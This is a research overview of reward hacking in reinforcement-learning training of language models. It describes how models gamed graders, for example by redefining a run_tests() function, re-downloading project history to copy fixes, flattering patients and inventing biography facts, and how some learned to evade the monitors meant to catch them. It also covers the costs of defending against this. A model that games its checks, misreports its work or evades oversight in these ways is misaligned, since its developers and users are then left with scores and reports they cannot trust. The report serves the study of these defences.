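# What It Costs AI Developers to Keep Reward Hacking Out of Training

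## How cheating enters training and what removing it involves

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program makes attempts, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more frequent. AI companies use it to teach language models to write software, solve math problems and operate office programs. Its weakness is that a model can earn a high score, or reward, without doing what the task's designer intended. This is called reward hacking, whether it happens in training or in testing.

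Reward hacking is older than today's language models. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but not for progressing around it. The program found a lagoon where it circled and knocked over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, the program scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

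This was harmless in a video game, but developers now train language models on large collections of automatically scored tasks, where a model that learns to cheat is a worse product and possibly a dangerous one. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, attributes the problem to proxies. Developers want working code, but they can measure only whether the code passes some tests. They can narrow that gap, but doing so takes money, computing power and time, and they are competing with one another.

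### The training loop

An environment is a training task together with its simulated workspace, its tools and its grader, which is the program, model or rubric that turns an attempt into a reward. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and their suppliers for the research group Epoch AI. In a typical environment they describe, the workspace is a software project with a bug, the tools let the model read files and run commands, and the grader runs the project's tests. Developers build some environments themselves and buy others. Anthropic reportedly discussed buying over $1 billion worth in a year.

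In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model with about four billion parameters, on programming puzzles such as finding the median of two sorted lists. The grader runs the model's code on inputs with known correct outputs. The code earns 3 points for passing every test and another 0.5 for compiling.

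The prompt also includes the name of the function that will evaluate the answer, run_tests(). The model can exploit this by defining its own run_tests() in its answer, because the new function replaces the grader's. The new function can check one easy case, print some values and check nothing, or just return. The answer then receives the full 3.5 points whether or not it can find a median.

In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert reduces training to a short cycle of sampling several answers to each of several questions, then adjusting the model towards the answers that scored well. An episode is one attempt at one task, from prompt to reward. Wong and colleagues drew 16 puzzles at each of 400 steps and had the model attempt each puzzle 16 times, which makes 256 episodes per step.

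The adjustment follows a rule that, in simplified notation, looks like this:

Δθ ∝ A · ∇ log π(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and the gradient ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction to move the model's parameters θ to make that answer more likely. The advantage A is how much better the answer scored than the average attempt at the same task. The update makes the answer more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative.

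Suppose that of 16 attempts at the median puzzle, three solve it, twelve compile but give wrong results, and one overwrites the tests without solving anything. Four attempts earn 3.5 points and twelve earn 0.5, so the average is 1.25. The three real solutions and the fake one each score 2.25 points above the average. Wong and colleagues also rescale these differences by their spread, which changes the size of the training update but not its direction. The update uses no other information, so it reinforces both solving the puzzle and overwriting the tests. Overwriting also works on every puzzle in the collection, including the ones the model cannot solve.

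The rule also needs attempts at the same task to have different results. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from them and the computing power is wasted. This is why the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted tasks that the model solves sometimes but not always.

A hacked episode is one whose reward came from reward hacking. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) gives a practical test: a hacked attempt earns its reward while the loophole exists and fails once the loophole is gone. The test matters because an attempt can both cheat and solve the task. Some of the answers that Wong and colleagues sorted overwrote run_tests() but would have passed the real tests anyway, and others overwrote it so badly that they failed even their own version. A developer scanning for suspicious code would probably catch both kinds, though neither owes its reward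 to the hack.

### Four responses to a hackable task

The most direct response is to repair or remove the environment. A typical puzzle is easy to repair by running the tests from a separate program that the model's answer cannot redefine. Realistic environments are harder to repair. Alibaba's Qwen developers train coding models on real bugs from GitHub, the site where programmers share code, and a project's stored history can contain the fix the model is supposed to write. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), the developers removed the links and labels that led to later versions. Later in training, the model began reconnecting the project to GitHub or downloading the history with other commands. Cutting off the network would have interfered with legitimate work, since programmers need it to install packages and read documentation. The developers settled on blocking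 any command that contains both a project's web address and a word such as "git" or "curl".

Repair therefore takes expert hours, and takes them again whenever a more capable model finds another way to cheat. The developer also has to find the faulty environments first. For its audit, the Qwen Team, in *The Verification Horizon* (2026), used an AI agent that opens each project, runs commands and judges whether the instructions are clear and whether the tests match them. In the versions the team compared, the agent averaged between 24 and 37 turns, and most versions took a majority vote over three or five verdicts. This takes a good deal of computation before any training begins. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a process in which automated review flags an environment, a human decides whether the flag is right, the environment's owner fixes the fault,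 and the environment needs a new certificate before it can return to training. All of this takes calendar time. If the model has already learned the hack, the developer may also have to go back to an earlier saved copy and lose the training since then.

Removal is quicker, but it throws away what the task cost to build and whatever it could have taught.

Developers can instead strengthen the grader, as in *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a test of coding agents on long software projects. Its graders are designed as if the agent's code were hostile. They rebuild the program from source rather than use a finished file left in the workspace, and they run it under a restricted account that cannot read the expected outputs or write to the reward file. If fewer tests run than expected, the reward is zero. During development, the test's makers attacked their own graders with fake submissions to see what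 got through.

Security of this kind protects the tests, but the tests may still cover too little of what the user wanted. The Qwen Team describes a tradeoff among three kinds of grader. Unit tests are cheap and fairly hard to fool, but they check only a small part of what the user intended. A language model acting as judge can assess more of that intention, but a stronger model can learn to exploit it. Human experts can assess the most and are hard to game, but having them read every attempt is too expensive. The developer also has to pay for grading on every episode. A full run on the median puzzle and the other puzzles with it produces 256 × 400, or 102,400, episodes, so an extra second of grading per episode adds about 28 hours of machine time. The developer can spread that time over many machines but still has to pay for it.

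Another option is to leave the environment unchanged and deal with cheating during training by using a monitor, a classifier or model that flags suspected hacked episodes. The developer can screen out flagged episodes so that they do not affect the model's update, or keep them and subtract reward as a penalty, so that training discourages the cheating. If the penalty equals the 3 points for correct code, a successful overwrite earns 0.5 points, the same as a wrong answer that compiles. Wong and colleagues tried penalties from half to twice that size.

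Monitoring takes computing power beyond what grading uses. In the researchers' experiments, one monitor was a language model with 235 billion parameters, watching a model with four billion. Monitors also wrongly flag some honest attempts, and the work spent on those is wasted. The researchers usually set their monitors at a threshold that wrongly flagged about 5 percent of honest attempts in a validation set. At that rate, screening a run of 102,400 honest episodes would discard roughly 5,000 of them, after the developer had already paid to generate and grade them. Monitors also need updating during training. After each interval of training, the Qwen Team searched recent episodes for new tricks and added the recurring ones to the list of patterns that its monitor looked for.

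Unlike the other methods, inoculation prompting lets the cheating continue. The developer keeps hacked episodes but tells the model in the training prompt that hacking is allowed, then drops that instruction when people use the model. The developer hopes the model will learn to cheat only when told it may. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) proposed the method in *Inoculation Prompting* because better oversight "can be expensive or infeasible". They tested it on supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates a fixed set of written answers, and left reinforcement learning for future work.

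Others have since applied the technique to reinforcement learning. The training prompt in *Countdown-Code* (2026) tells the model that it can override the checking function. One in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tells it to "reward hack whenever you get the opportunity", explaining that this helps the developers understand their environments. In both cases the model sees the prompt while it makes its attempts. Wichers and colleagues had earlier outlined a different version, in which the model answers the ordinary prompt and the developer adds the permission just before the update.

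This response requires the least engineering of the four, because the developer only has to write a paragraph of text and run some trials to find wording that works. It does not recover the computing power that hacked episodes use. It also leaves the loophole open, so the training score no longer measures how well the model can program.

None of these measures is guaranteed to work, and developers can combine them. Residual hacking is the reward hacking that remains in training after a developer's checks.

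### Real and apparent cost

A developer who closes a loophole should expect the model's score to fall. For example, a model trained with the loophole open might solve 25 of 100 puzzles and overwrite the tests on another 45, for a score of 70 (the figures are invented). If the developer then closes the loophole and retests the same model, and it can't solve any of those 45 puzzles, its score drops to 25. The model has lost no ability, because it had earned the other 45 points by overwriting tests.

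Suppose next that a second model, trained with the loophole closed from the start, solves 40. That is 15 points better than the first model's score without cheating, although the clean run looks 30 points worse next to the original score of 70.

Comparisons should use true performance, meaning how often the model does the task as intended when the loophole is closed. If the measured score falls but true performance stays the same or rises, the model hasn't become worse at the task. Developers lose only whatever true performance drops, plus the money, computing power and time they spend on removing the cheating.

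Researchers estimate true performance in more than one way. The Qwen Team splits the ordinary pass rate, "Resolved", in two: "Hacked Resolved" counts passes that set off the monitor, and "Clean Resolved" counts the rest. This is convenient, but a hack that the monitor misses counts as clean, and an honest solution that it wrongly flags counts as a failure. Wong and colleagues avoid these errors by retesting the trained model with the loophole disabled. They also train a reference model on the same puzzles without the loophole, for the same number of steps, to show what honest training would have achieved.

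Even comparing runs at an equal number of steps understates the cost of preventing cheating, because a large monitor makes a run more expensive and engineers spend weeks on repairs. A fairer test would give two teams the same chips, staff and release date, then compare their models' true performance on the day of release. One team would spend part of its budget on audits, better graders and monitoring, while the other would put everything into more training. The first team would not necessarily lose, since its rival might spend much of its extra computing power on episodes that teach the model to overwrite tests.

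Researchers often call the burden of a safety measure a "safety tax". *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) uses the term for both the complexity of implementing a measure and the loss of general capability, and argues that developers are more likely to adopt a measure when the tax is low. The narrower term "competitiveness cost" covers the capability, money or time that a developer gives up relative to rivals by removing reward hacking, so it excludes expenses that every developer bears equally. A drop in measured scores can still lose a developer business without any real loss of capability if customers see only the scores.

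How much a developer loses by removing reward hacking, measured in true performance for equal computing power and time, could depend heavily on the loophole. One might take an afternoon to close, while another might require a slower grader on every episode.

How much a developer loses by removing hacked episodes depends partly on whether they teach anything useful. A model that learns to overwrite a test has practised reading instructions closely and working out how software behaves, both of which a good programmer needs, but it has also practised not solving the problem. Screening out these episodes discards useful training if the skills carry over to honest work; otherwise, the episodes were a waste from the start.

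Developers also have to decide when to stop checking. Each further round takes staff time, delays release, and probably catches rarer faults than the round before. Competition might lead developers to tolerate hacking they could still remove, because a rival may release first.

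## Theory: what rewarding, discarding or penalising a cheated attempt does to learning

What a developer loses by removing a hacked episode depends partly on what the training algorithm would have done with it. Wong and colleagues used group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm simple enough to work out by hand what happens when the developer keeps, drops or penalises a hacked episode.

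### Sixteen attempts at one task

GRPO calculates each attempt's advantage from the rewards of the whole group of attempts at the same task:

A = (r − m) / σ

Here r is the attempt's reward, m is the group's average reward, and σ is the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread around the average. Only relative rewards matter, so the advantages are the same whether a pass and a failure earn 1 and 0 or, as in the median puzzle, 3.5 and 0.5.

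Suppose the model solves a puzzle honestly in 4 of 16 attempts, hacks the tests in another 4, and fails in the other 8. If the developer does nothing, half the attempts earn 1 and half earn 0, so the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Each pass, honest or not, gets an advantage of +1, and each failure gets −1. The other rows come from the same formula.

| What the developer does with the hacks | Honest pass | Hack | Failure |
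|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves them alone | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Drops them | +1.41 | none | −0.71 |
| Scores them zero | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

Discarding or penalising cheated attempts strengthens the push towards honest solutions, because a pass scores further above the average when fewer attempts pass. Discarding them wastes a quarter of the attempts, so the developer would have to generate about 21, a third more, to end up with 16 usable ones.

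Dropping a hack also does nothing to discourage it. Training makes failures less likely, and since probabilities add up to 100 percent, some of the probability that failures lose can go to the hack. In a simplified model with one adjustable score for each of the three kinds of attempt, the hack in this example still becomes more common, at a quarter to a third of the speed it would if it were left in. Real language models share parameters between behaviours, so the effect could be larger, smaller or reversed. Developers also have to decide which attempts count as hacks. When Wong and colleagues screened with perfect labels, they dropped only attempts that owed their reward to the hack. They kept attempts that overwrote the tests but also solved the puzzle, and hacking still took hold in four of ten runs.

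Scoring the hacks zero uses all 16 attempts and discourages hacking as much as it discourages any other failure. In the median puzzle, the 3-point penalty does the same. A heavier penalty isn't necessarily better. Subtracting 6 points leaves each hack with −2.5, which pulls the average reward down to what a failure earns. The advantages become +1.41 for an honest pass, −1.41 for a hack and exactly 0 for a failure, so the update no longer discourages ordinary wrong answers.

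These results depend little on the exact version of the algorithm. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, describes a variant called Dr. GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Using it makes every number in the table smaller but doesn't change any signs.

### Tasks at the edge of the model's ability

On a harder puzzle, 4 attempts might hack the tests while the other 12 fail. If the developer lets the hacks keep their reward, each hack gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Honest passes and failures got the same advantages in the last row of the table, but here the model learns to overwrite tests.

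If the developer drops the hacks, the 12 failures that remain all have the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Scoring the hacks zero has the same result, because all 16 attempts then earn the same reward. The 6-point penalty produces advantages of −1.73 for hacks and +0.58 for failures, but this only teaches the model to fail without hacking. Wong and colleagues saw something like this in a few runs with heavy penalties, where the model learned to return trivial code that the monitor did not flag.

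None of these choices teaches the model to solve the puzzle. A developer who drops the hacks avoids teaching the model to cheat, but still spends computation on 16 attempts that produce no learning. Some training systems then replace the group with one from another task, which uses more computation and shifts training towards easier problems.

How often this happens depends on how hard the task is. The next table gives the chance that a group of 16 attempts contains at least one honest pass, for a model that never hacks and for one that hacks in half its attempts.

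| Solve rate of honest attempts | No hacking | Half the attempts are hacks |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 99% | 88% |
| 5% | 56% | 33% |
| 1% | 15% | 8% |

On the easiest of these tasks, hacking uses up half the attempts but ruins only about one useful group in nine. At a solve rate of 5 percent, it ruins about two in five. Screening can't recover these groups because it happens after the model has used the attempts. An advantage of repairing an environment over monitoring it is that closing the loophole can recover them, if the model then tries to solve the puzzle.

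Even a group with an honest pass teaches less when the task is hard. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive how fast a model improves on a single task under GRPO. With a perfect grader, large groups and small updates, the speed is proportional to

[s(1 − s)]^(3/2)

where s is the share of attempts that solve the task. Learning is fastest at a solve rate of 50 percent. At 5 percent it is about 12 times slower, and at zero it stops, because the algorithm can only make more frequent what the model already does sometimes.

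Discarding hacks does much less harm on easy tasks. If 14 attempts solve a puzzle and 2 hack it, dropping the hacks leaves 14 passes with identical rewards and no signal, but the model had little left to learn from that puzzle. The harm therefore falls mostly on tasks that the model can only just solve or can't yet solve, which are the valuable ones for a developer trying to extend what the model can do.

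### When honest work pays

So far we have assumed that the developer knows which attempts are hacks. A real monitor misses some hacks and wrongly flags some honest attempts, so whether cheating still earns more reward on average than honest work depends on how accurate the monitor is and how often honest attempts succeed.

Let t be the share of hacks that the monitor catches, f the share of honest attempts that it wrongly flags, and P the penalty. With the rewards from the median puzzle, the average payoffs are:

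Hacking: 3.5 − tP

Honest work: 0.5 + 3s − fP

Wong and colleagues simulated a monitor that was right 90 percent of the time, and put the expected reward at 0.8 for hacking and about 1.25 for honest work. They do not show the calculation, but one can reconstruct it using their appendices, which set the standard penalty equal to the 3 points for correct code and put the solve rate at about 35 percent around the time hacking takes off. Hacking then earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8, and honest work earns 0.5 + 3 × 0.35 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25. Their explanation mentions penalties only on correct attempts that the monitor wrongly flags. Counting only those penalties would give about 1.45 for honest work, so the published figure must also include penalties on honest attempts that fail.

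Setting the payoffs against each other gives a break-even rule. Honest work pays better when

s > 1 − (t − f) × P/3

When the monitor catches 90 percent of hacks and the penalty is 3, training favours hacking on puzzles that the model solves less than 20 percent of the time. On a puzzle that it solves 10 percent of the time, for example, honest work earns 0.5 on average and hacking earns 0.8.

With ordinary monitors, the model needs a higher solve rate before honest work earns more reward than hacking. Before training, the main language-model judge that Wong and colleagues used caught 67 percent of hacks in the coding environment and wrongly flagged 3.5 percent of honest attempts. By the same rule, honest work earns more only above a solve rate of about 36 percent. Their standard probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activity of the model being trained, caught 51 percent of hacks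 and wrongly flagged almost 10 percent of honest attempts, which raises the threshold to near 59 percent. The model started out solving about 20 percent of the puzzles, so hacking earned more reward on average against either monitor even before the model had learned to evade them.

A larger penalty lowers the threshold. With the 90 percent monitor, a penalty of 3.75 is enough for honest work to earn at least as much reward as hacking, on average, at any solve rate. If a monitor flags honest work as often as hacks, no penalty helps. Larger penalties also make false alarms more harmful. With a penalty of 6, a correct solution that the monitor wrongly flags earns −2.5, while broken code that compiles and is not flagged earns 0.5, so training pushes the model away from the correct answer. Screening would only have discarded the correct solution. Wong and colleagues found that heavier penalties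 suppressed hacking better but encouraged evasion.

The rule applies to each task separately, so many puzzles can fall below the threshold even when the average solve rate is 35 percent. If the model can tell which puzzles are hard, it earns the most reward by solving the easy ones and cheating on the rest. A developer could remove every task below the threshold, and Wong and colleagues did find less hacking with easier puzzles. But the removed tasks are also the ones that would have pushed the model to improve, so losing them is one way that preventing reward hacking makes a developer less competitive.

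The break-even rule describes only incentives. A model can't learn a hack it never tries, and it may keep using a hack that no longer earns more reward than honest attempts if training has already made those attempts rare.

### Graders that make random mistakes

The difference t − f also appears in the theory of faulty graders, where it is called Youden's index, or J. J is the share of right answers a grader accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. A perfect grader has a J of 1, one that accepts and rejects at random has a J of 0, and one that accepts a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones has a negative J.

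Rad and colleagues show that, under GRPO, right answers get a higher average advantage than wrong ones by

J / σ

where σ is now the standard deviation of the rewards that the faulty grader gives out. If J is positive, the model improves. If J is zero it drifts, and if J is negative it gets worse. Their phrase for the positive case is "rate, not fate": mistakes slow the model down, but with enough training it should reach the same accuracy as with a perfect grader. By their estimate, a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps.

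This is reassuring only if the grader's mistakes are random, so that every wrong answer is equally likely to get through. Training must also last long enough, and a developer racing a rival to release may not be able to double it. Many training systems also include a KL penalty, which holds the model close to its starting point. Rad and colleagues show that with such a penalty the model settles short of full accuracy, at a level that depends on J, so the grader's mistakes can lower final accuracy as well as slow learning.

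Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, explain one case in which a model can still learn despite many grading errors. Suppose that a grader sometimes swaps every pass with every failure in a group, so that all the advantages change sign. If this happens to a fraction p of groups, the average advantage is 1 − 2p times what it would be with a correct grader. With one group in five reversed, the model still learns in the right direction at 60 percent of full strength. Mistakes on single attempts are harder to analyse because they also change the average and spread of the group's scores, which alters the advantages of attempts that the grader scored correctly.

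For graders with the same J, the formula from Rad and colleagues favours a strict grader, which rejects right answers, when the solve rate is low, and a lax one, which accepts wrong answers, when it is high. The figures here are calculated from the formula, not taken from their paper. Suppose J is 0.3 and the solve rate is 20 percent. A grader that accepts every right answer and 70 percent of wrong ones passes 76 percent of attempts, so a pass does little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A grader that rejects every wrong answer and 70 percent of right ones passes only 6 percent of attempts, all of them correct. Learning is about 1.8 times as fast with the strict grader. At a solve rate of 80 percent, it is faster with the lax grader by the same factor, and at 50 percent the two are equal.

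That comparison assumes very large groups. In a group of eight, the strict grader would pass no attempts about 61 percent of the time, leaving no learning signal. Allowing for this cuts the strict grader's lead at a 20 percent solve rate from 1.8 times to about 1.2 times. This fits the modest gap Rad and colleagues measured at a J of 0.3 with groups of eight. The model trained with the strict grader solved 16.0 percent of test problems, and the one trained with the lax grader solved 14.6 percent.

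Plesner and colleagues also tried unequal error rates, but concluded that they could not tell from their design which kind of mistake does more harm in general. When mistakes are random, there is a case for strict graders, but it is fairly weak and applies mainly to hard tasks.

### Mistakes the model can cause

Reward hacking breaks the assumption that the grader's mistakes are random. A grader with a loophole makes mistakes on particular kinds of answers, and the model can learn to produce more of those answers.

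In the first example, the grader accepted all 4 honest solutions and 4 of the 12 attempts that failed to solve the puzzle, so its J was 0.67. If J stayed at 0.67, the model would learn more slowly but still approach full accuracy. But training reinforces hacks, so the grader accepts a growing share of the wrong attempts. If every attempt that doesn't solve the puzzle becomes a hack, the grader accepts everything and J falls to zero. This happens without any change to the grader, so measuring its error rate before training would not have revealed the problem.

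The training score would not reveal it either. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, divides attempts into correct, hacked and rejected, and defines the expected reward as the share of correct attempts plus the share of hacked ones. If correct attempts fall from 40 to 30 percent while hacked ones rise from 10 to 40 percent, the reward rises from 50 to 70 percent even though the model has become worse at the task.

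Whether a model learns the hack or the honest solution depends partly on which is more common at the start. Rad and colleagues show that when a task has several correct solutions, GRPO gradually concentrates on whichever was most likely to begin with. A grader that accepts a hack treats it as another correct solution, so the same mathematics should apply. On an easy task, a common honest method can then displace a rare hack, but on a hard task honest solutions may be too rare to do so. The analysis probably understates the danger because it covers one task at a time. Overwriting the tests earns reward on every puzzle, while a method for finding medians works on only a few.

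In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) offer a way to predict how much damage a loophole will do. They calculate its "conditional advantage", which is the average advantage a perfect grader would have given to the attempts that trigger the grader's mistake. If such attempts are common at the start and the conditional advantage is positive, the model tends to stop improving too early, because it can collect full reward without getting better. If they are common and the conditional advantage is negative, training reinforces behaviour that gets in the way of the task, and performance can collapse.

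They tested this on arithmetic problems with graders that accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model mostly kept reasoning correctly and its progress levelled off. When the word was "python", it learned to write imitation code followed by an arbitrary result, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

In the 16-attempt example, the conditional advantage of hacking is −0.58, the score a hack gets when the developer counts it as a failure. This makes test overwriting dangerous whenever it is common. Egashira and colleagues found that rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage tended to die out, but a rare hack may still start to spread on hard tasks. If the model never solves a puzzle, a perfect grader would give every attempt the same score, so the conditional advantage of hacking would be zero and training would not discourage it.

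Some wrong acceptances are harder to exploit. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studies math answers that are correct despite flawed reasoning. If a fraction α of attempts use valid reasoning, and flawed reasoning reaches the right answer with probability ε, the average reward is about α + ε(1 − α). As long as ε stays small and fixed, valid reasoning still earns more reward, but rewarding the lucky answers also reinforces the flawed reasoning behind them.

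Their remedy is to generate extra attempts and screen them. The developer ranks the passes by a second model's score for the reasoning steps and drops the lowest-ranked, while keeping passes and failures as evenly balanced as possible. The developer uses the score only to choose which attempts to keep, not as part of the reward, because a model trained to maximise it could learn to exploit it. The filter is wasteful, however. In a sample of 2,000 answers, about 26 percent of the correct ones had flawed reasoning, and dropping the lower-ranked half of the correct answers removed about two-thirds of those. At those rates, the filter discards about 17 flawed passes and 33 sound ones out of every 100.

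Strict graders also make systematic mistakes, but these seem less dangerous. In an extreme test, Egashira and colleagues had the grader reject every correct answer written in English. One of the models learned to answer in Chinese and, after a delay, still improved at arithmetic. But if a grader rejects every answer in a category of tasks, the model learns nothing from those tasks.

Gupta and Joshi likewise found in their survey that random mistakes mostly slow learning, but that learning stalls or collapses when a model can trigger wrong acceptances. They found no theory like Rad and colleagues' that covers mistakes a model can exploit, so nobody can yet calculate how much damage a given loophole will do. The survey includes two methods that correct the training update for a grader's known error rates, but both assume random mistakes, and neither had been tried against a loophole.

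A developer who can't repair a grader therefore has good reason to err on the strict side, for example by setting a monitor to flag more attempts, even if that means more false alarms. False alarms again do the most harm on hard tasks, where a wrongly flagged solution may have been the only honest pass in its group.

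## Controlled experiments: performance when cheating is removed, penalised or left in

Researchers can measure on a small scale how much damage a loophole does. They train copies of one model with the loophole closed, open, or open with a defence in place, then compare the copies' true performance.

Wong and colleagues did this with Qwen3-4B on the coding puzzles and two other tasks. They ran each condition ten times because the outcome can depend on the order of the training problems. In the medical task, the model answers patients' questions. Each patient adds a leading question, and half of these suggest a wrong answer, such as that smoking strengthens the gums. An answer that agrees with a physician's earns 1 point. The model can also earn half a point through flattery, by giving a wrong answer that agrees with the patient.

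In the third task, the model writes one-paragraph biographies of famous people. It earns reward for the number of facts, the share of them that are true, and the quality of the writing. The loophole is a doubled weight on the number of facts, which lets the model increase its reward by inventing them.

### Coding puzzles

Without a defence, hacking became the dominant strategy in all ten coding runs. Penalties based on the standard probe or judge failed to prevent this in most runs. With the loophole closed, the models trained under the judge solved slightly more puzzles than the untrained model, and those trained under the probe solved slightly fewer. Both did far worse than models that had trained without the loophole. A developer in this position would have paid for the training and the monitor but gained almost nothing from either.

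With a stronger judge, training raised the model's solve rate by about seven percentage points instead of less than one. The trained model solved 12.7 percent of the test puzzles with Qwen3 235B as the judge and 19.4 percent with GLM 5.1, a larger model. The untrained model solved about 12 percent, judging by the researchers' cut-off for a collapsed run, which was half the untrained rate, or about 6 percent.

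Before training, GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B each classified about 85 percent of a set of sample answers correctly and caught 67 percent of the hacks. Models often learned to evade the monitors they trained against, and the more capable judges lost less of their accuracy when this happened. A developer who relied on the usual test, accuracy on a fixed set of answers, would have had no reason to choose GLM 5.1. It was the better judge, but it requires nearly twice as much computation, using 40 billion parameters per token against 22 billion for Qwen3 235B.

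Random mistakes did less harm, as the theory predicts. The researchers simulated weaker monitors by flipping some correct labels at random. Even a simulated monitor that was right only 70 percent of the time did at least as well as the ordinary probe and judge, which had scored 76 and 86 percent before training.

Training on easier puzzles also reduced hacking. The researchers built an easier training set of the same size, on which the model initially solved 49 percent of puzzles instead of 20 percent. Hacking took over in 60 percent of unmonitored runs on the easy set, compared with 100 percent on the hard one, and began about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of the easy runs barely changed the result, so the easier puzzles did more than delay the hacking.

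Models trained on easier puzzles scored about 4 points higher on the same test than models trained on hard ones, so dropping hard tasks didn't hurt their performance here. But both groups could use the loophole, and hard puzzles might still be the better choice where nothing can be hacked.

### Flattery and invented facts

The researchers then applied these lessons to the other two tasks. They set the monitors to flag more attempts and replaced some hard problems with easier ones. They also switched to a stronger judge or, when using a probe, screened out flagged attempts instead of penalising them.

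In the medical task, the improved probe reduced hacking by 22.4 percentage points and performance by 1.2 points. The improved judge reduced hacking by 23.2 points with no loss of performance. Both brought hacking down to the level of a model trained without the loophole. These changes are relative to the unmonitored model, so any performance loss is roughly what a careful developer would give up against a rival who ignored the problem.

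In the coding task, by contrast, leaving the cheating in badly hurt the model's performance. The rewards probably explain the difference. Overwriting the tests earns as much reward as solving the puzzle, but flattery earns only half as much as a correct diagnosis, so the model can still increase its reward by learning medicine. The researchers also measured medical performance on questions without hints, which a model that flatters patients can still answer well.

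The 1.2 points don't include the extra computing power needed. To catch more of the flattery, the researchers lowered the probe's threshold, which raised its catch rate on sample answers from 18 to 75 percent and its false alarm rate from 10 to 48 percent. At the higher false alarm rate, a developer who discards flagged attempts has to generate almost twice as many honest ones to keep the same number.

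The loss is clearer in the biographies. Scores in the table run from 0 to 1, and accuracy is the share of a biography's claims that a second model could confirm from Wikipedia.

| Model | Detail | Accuracy | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Trained without the loophole | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Unmonitored | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| First judge | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Improved judge | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
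| Improved probe | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.37 |

The improved judge cut hacking by 86.2 points, and its biographies were about as detailed and well written as those from clean training. But only 32 percent of their claims were accurate, against 49 percent after clean training. The improved probe cut hacking by 9 points and did not improve accuracy.

The researchers' overall performance measure hides these differences because it adds the three scores together, less a small deduction for overly simple prose. The unmonitored model, which makes up nine facts in ten, gets the highest total, 1.46. The model with the improved judge gets 1.25, and clean training can't have scored more than 1.40.

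Wong and colleagues conclude that "no intervention method fully mitigated reward hacking without impacting performance". The improved judge in the medical task comes closest to an exception, but the model still sometimes agreed with patients who were wrong, as it had before any training.

### Perfect labels and real monitors

An earlier benchmark by Wong and the same advisers, from December 2025, had more hopeful results. It later became *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. According to its abstract, the best defences "achieve comparable performance" to training without the loophole. In some runs in the December version, the researchers ran the real tests on every attempt, so they knew exactly which ones had cheated. With these perfect labels, both penalties and screening produced models that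 matched or beat the clean baseline.

Most of the difference between the two sets of results comes from the quality of the monitors. No developer has perfect labels for a loophole it hasn't found. In December, the best realistic monitor was a probe trained on examples of this hack and two similar ones, and using it to apply penalties almost eliminated hacking. The standard probe in the November 2026 study was trained on general examples of deception and flattery, and it caught only about half the hacks in the coding task.

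A further experiment in November supports this explanation. The researchers collected hacks from three unmonitored runs, labelled them and trained a new probe on them. The probe detected 92 percent of hacks on a test set, and it again suppressed hacking when they used it in training. But a developer who wants such a probe has to let several training runs learn to hack, identify and label the hacks, and then start training again.

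Luck may also have played a part. The December benchmark had three runs per condition and stopped at 200 steps, while the later November study had ten and went on to 400. Screening with perfect labels looked safe in the benchmark but failed in four of ten runs in the later study. If the true failure rate is 40 percent, all three runs would succeed about 22 percent of the time. The small lead over the clean baseline could also be luck.

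### Paying for a defence that isn't needed

A developer rarely knows which tasks have loopholes, so it has to run its monitor on tasks without them too. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, measured the downside of doing this. They used much the same coding task and trained each model both with and without the loophole.

Their two defences were a penalty from a language-model judge, Claude 4.5 Haiku, and a reward reduction based on the internal activity of the model being trained. For the second, they first recorded how this activity differs between sentences about taking shortcuts and matching sentences about doing the job properly. During training, they reduced the reward for attempts whose activity leaned unusually far towards the shortcut side. The table gives results for Phi-4-mini, a model with about four billion parameters. "Solves" is always measured with the loophole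 closed.

| Defence | Loophole in training: hacks | Loophole in training: solves | No loophole in training: solves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 1.2% | 15.2% |
| Judge penalty | 31.6% | 8.1% | 15.0% |
| Shortcut discount | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.0% |

Leaving the loophole open lowered the model's score by 14 points. The shortcut discount recovered about 11 of those points, and the judge about 7. Where there was nothing to hack, either defence lowered the score by 0.2 points, which is within the margin of error. A less refined version of the discount, which subtracted a fixed amount from high-scoring attempts, lowered the score on the clean task by 2.5 points, although Wu and Tang attribute this to sampling variation too.

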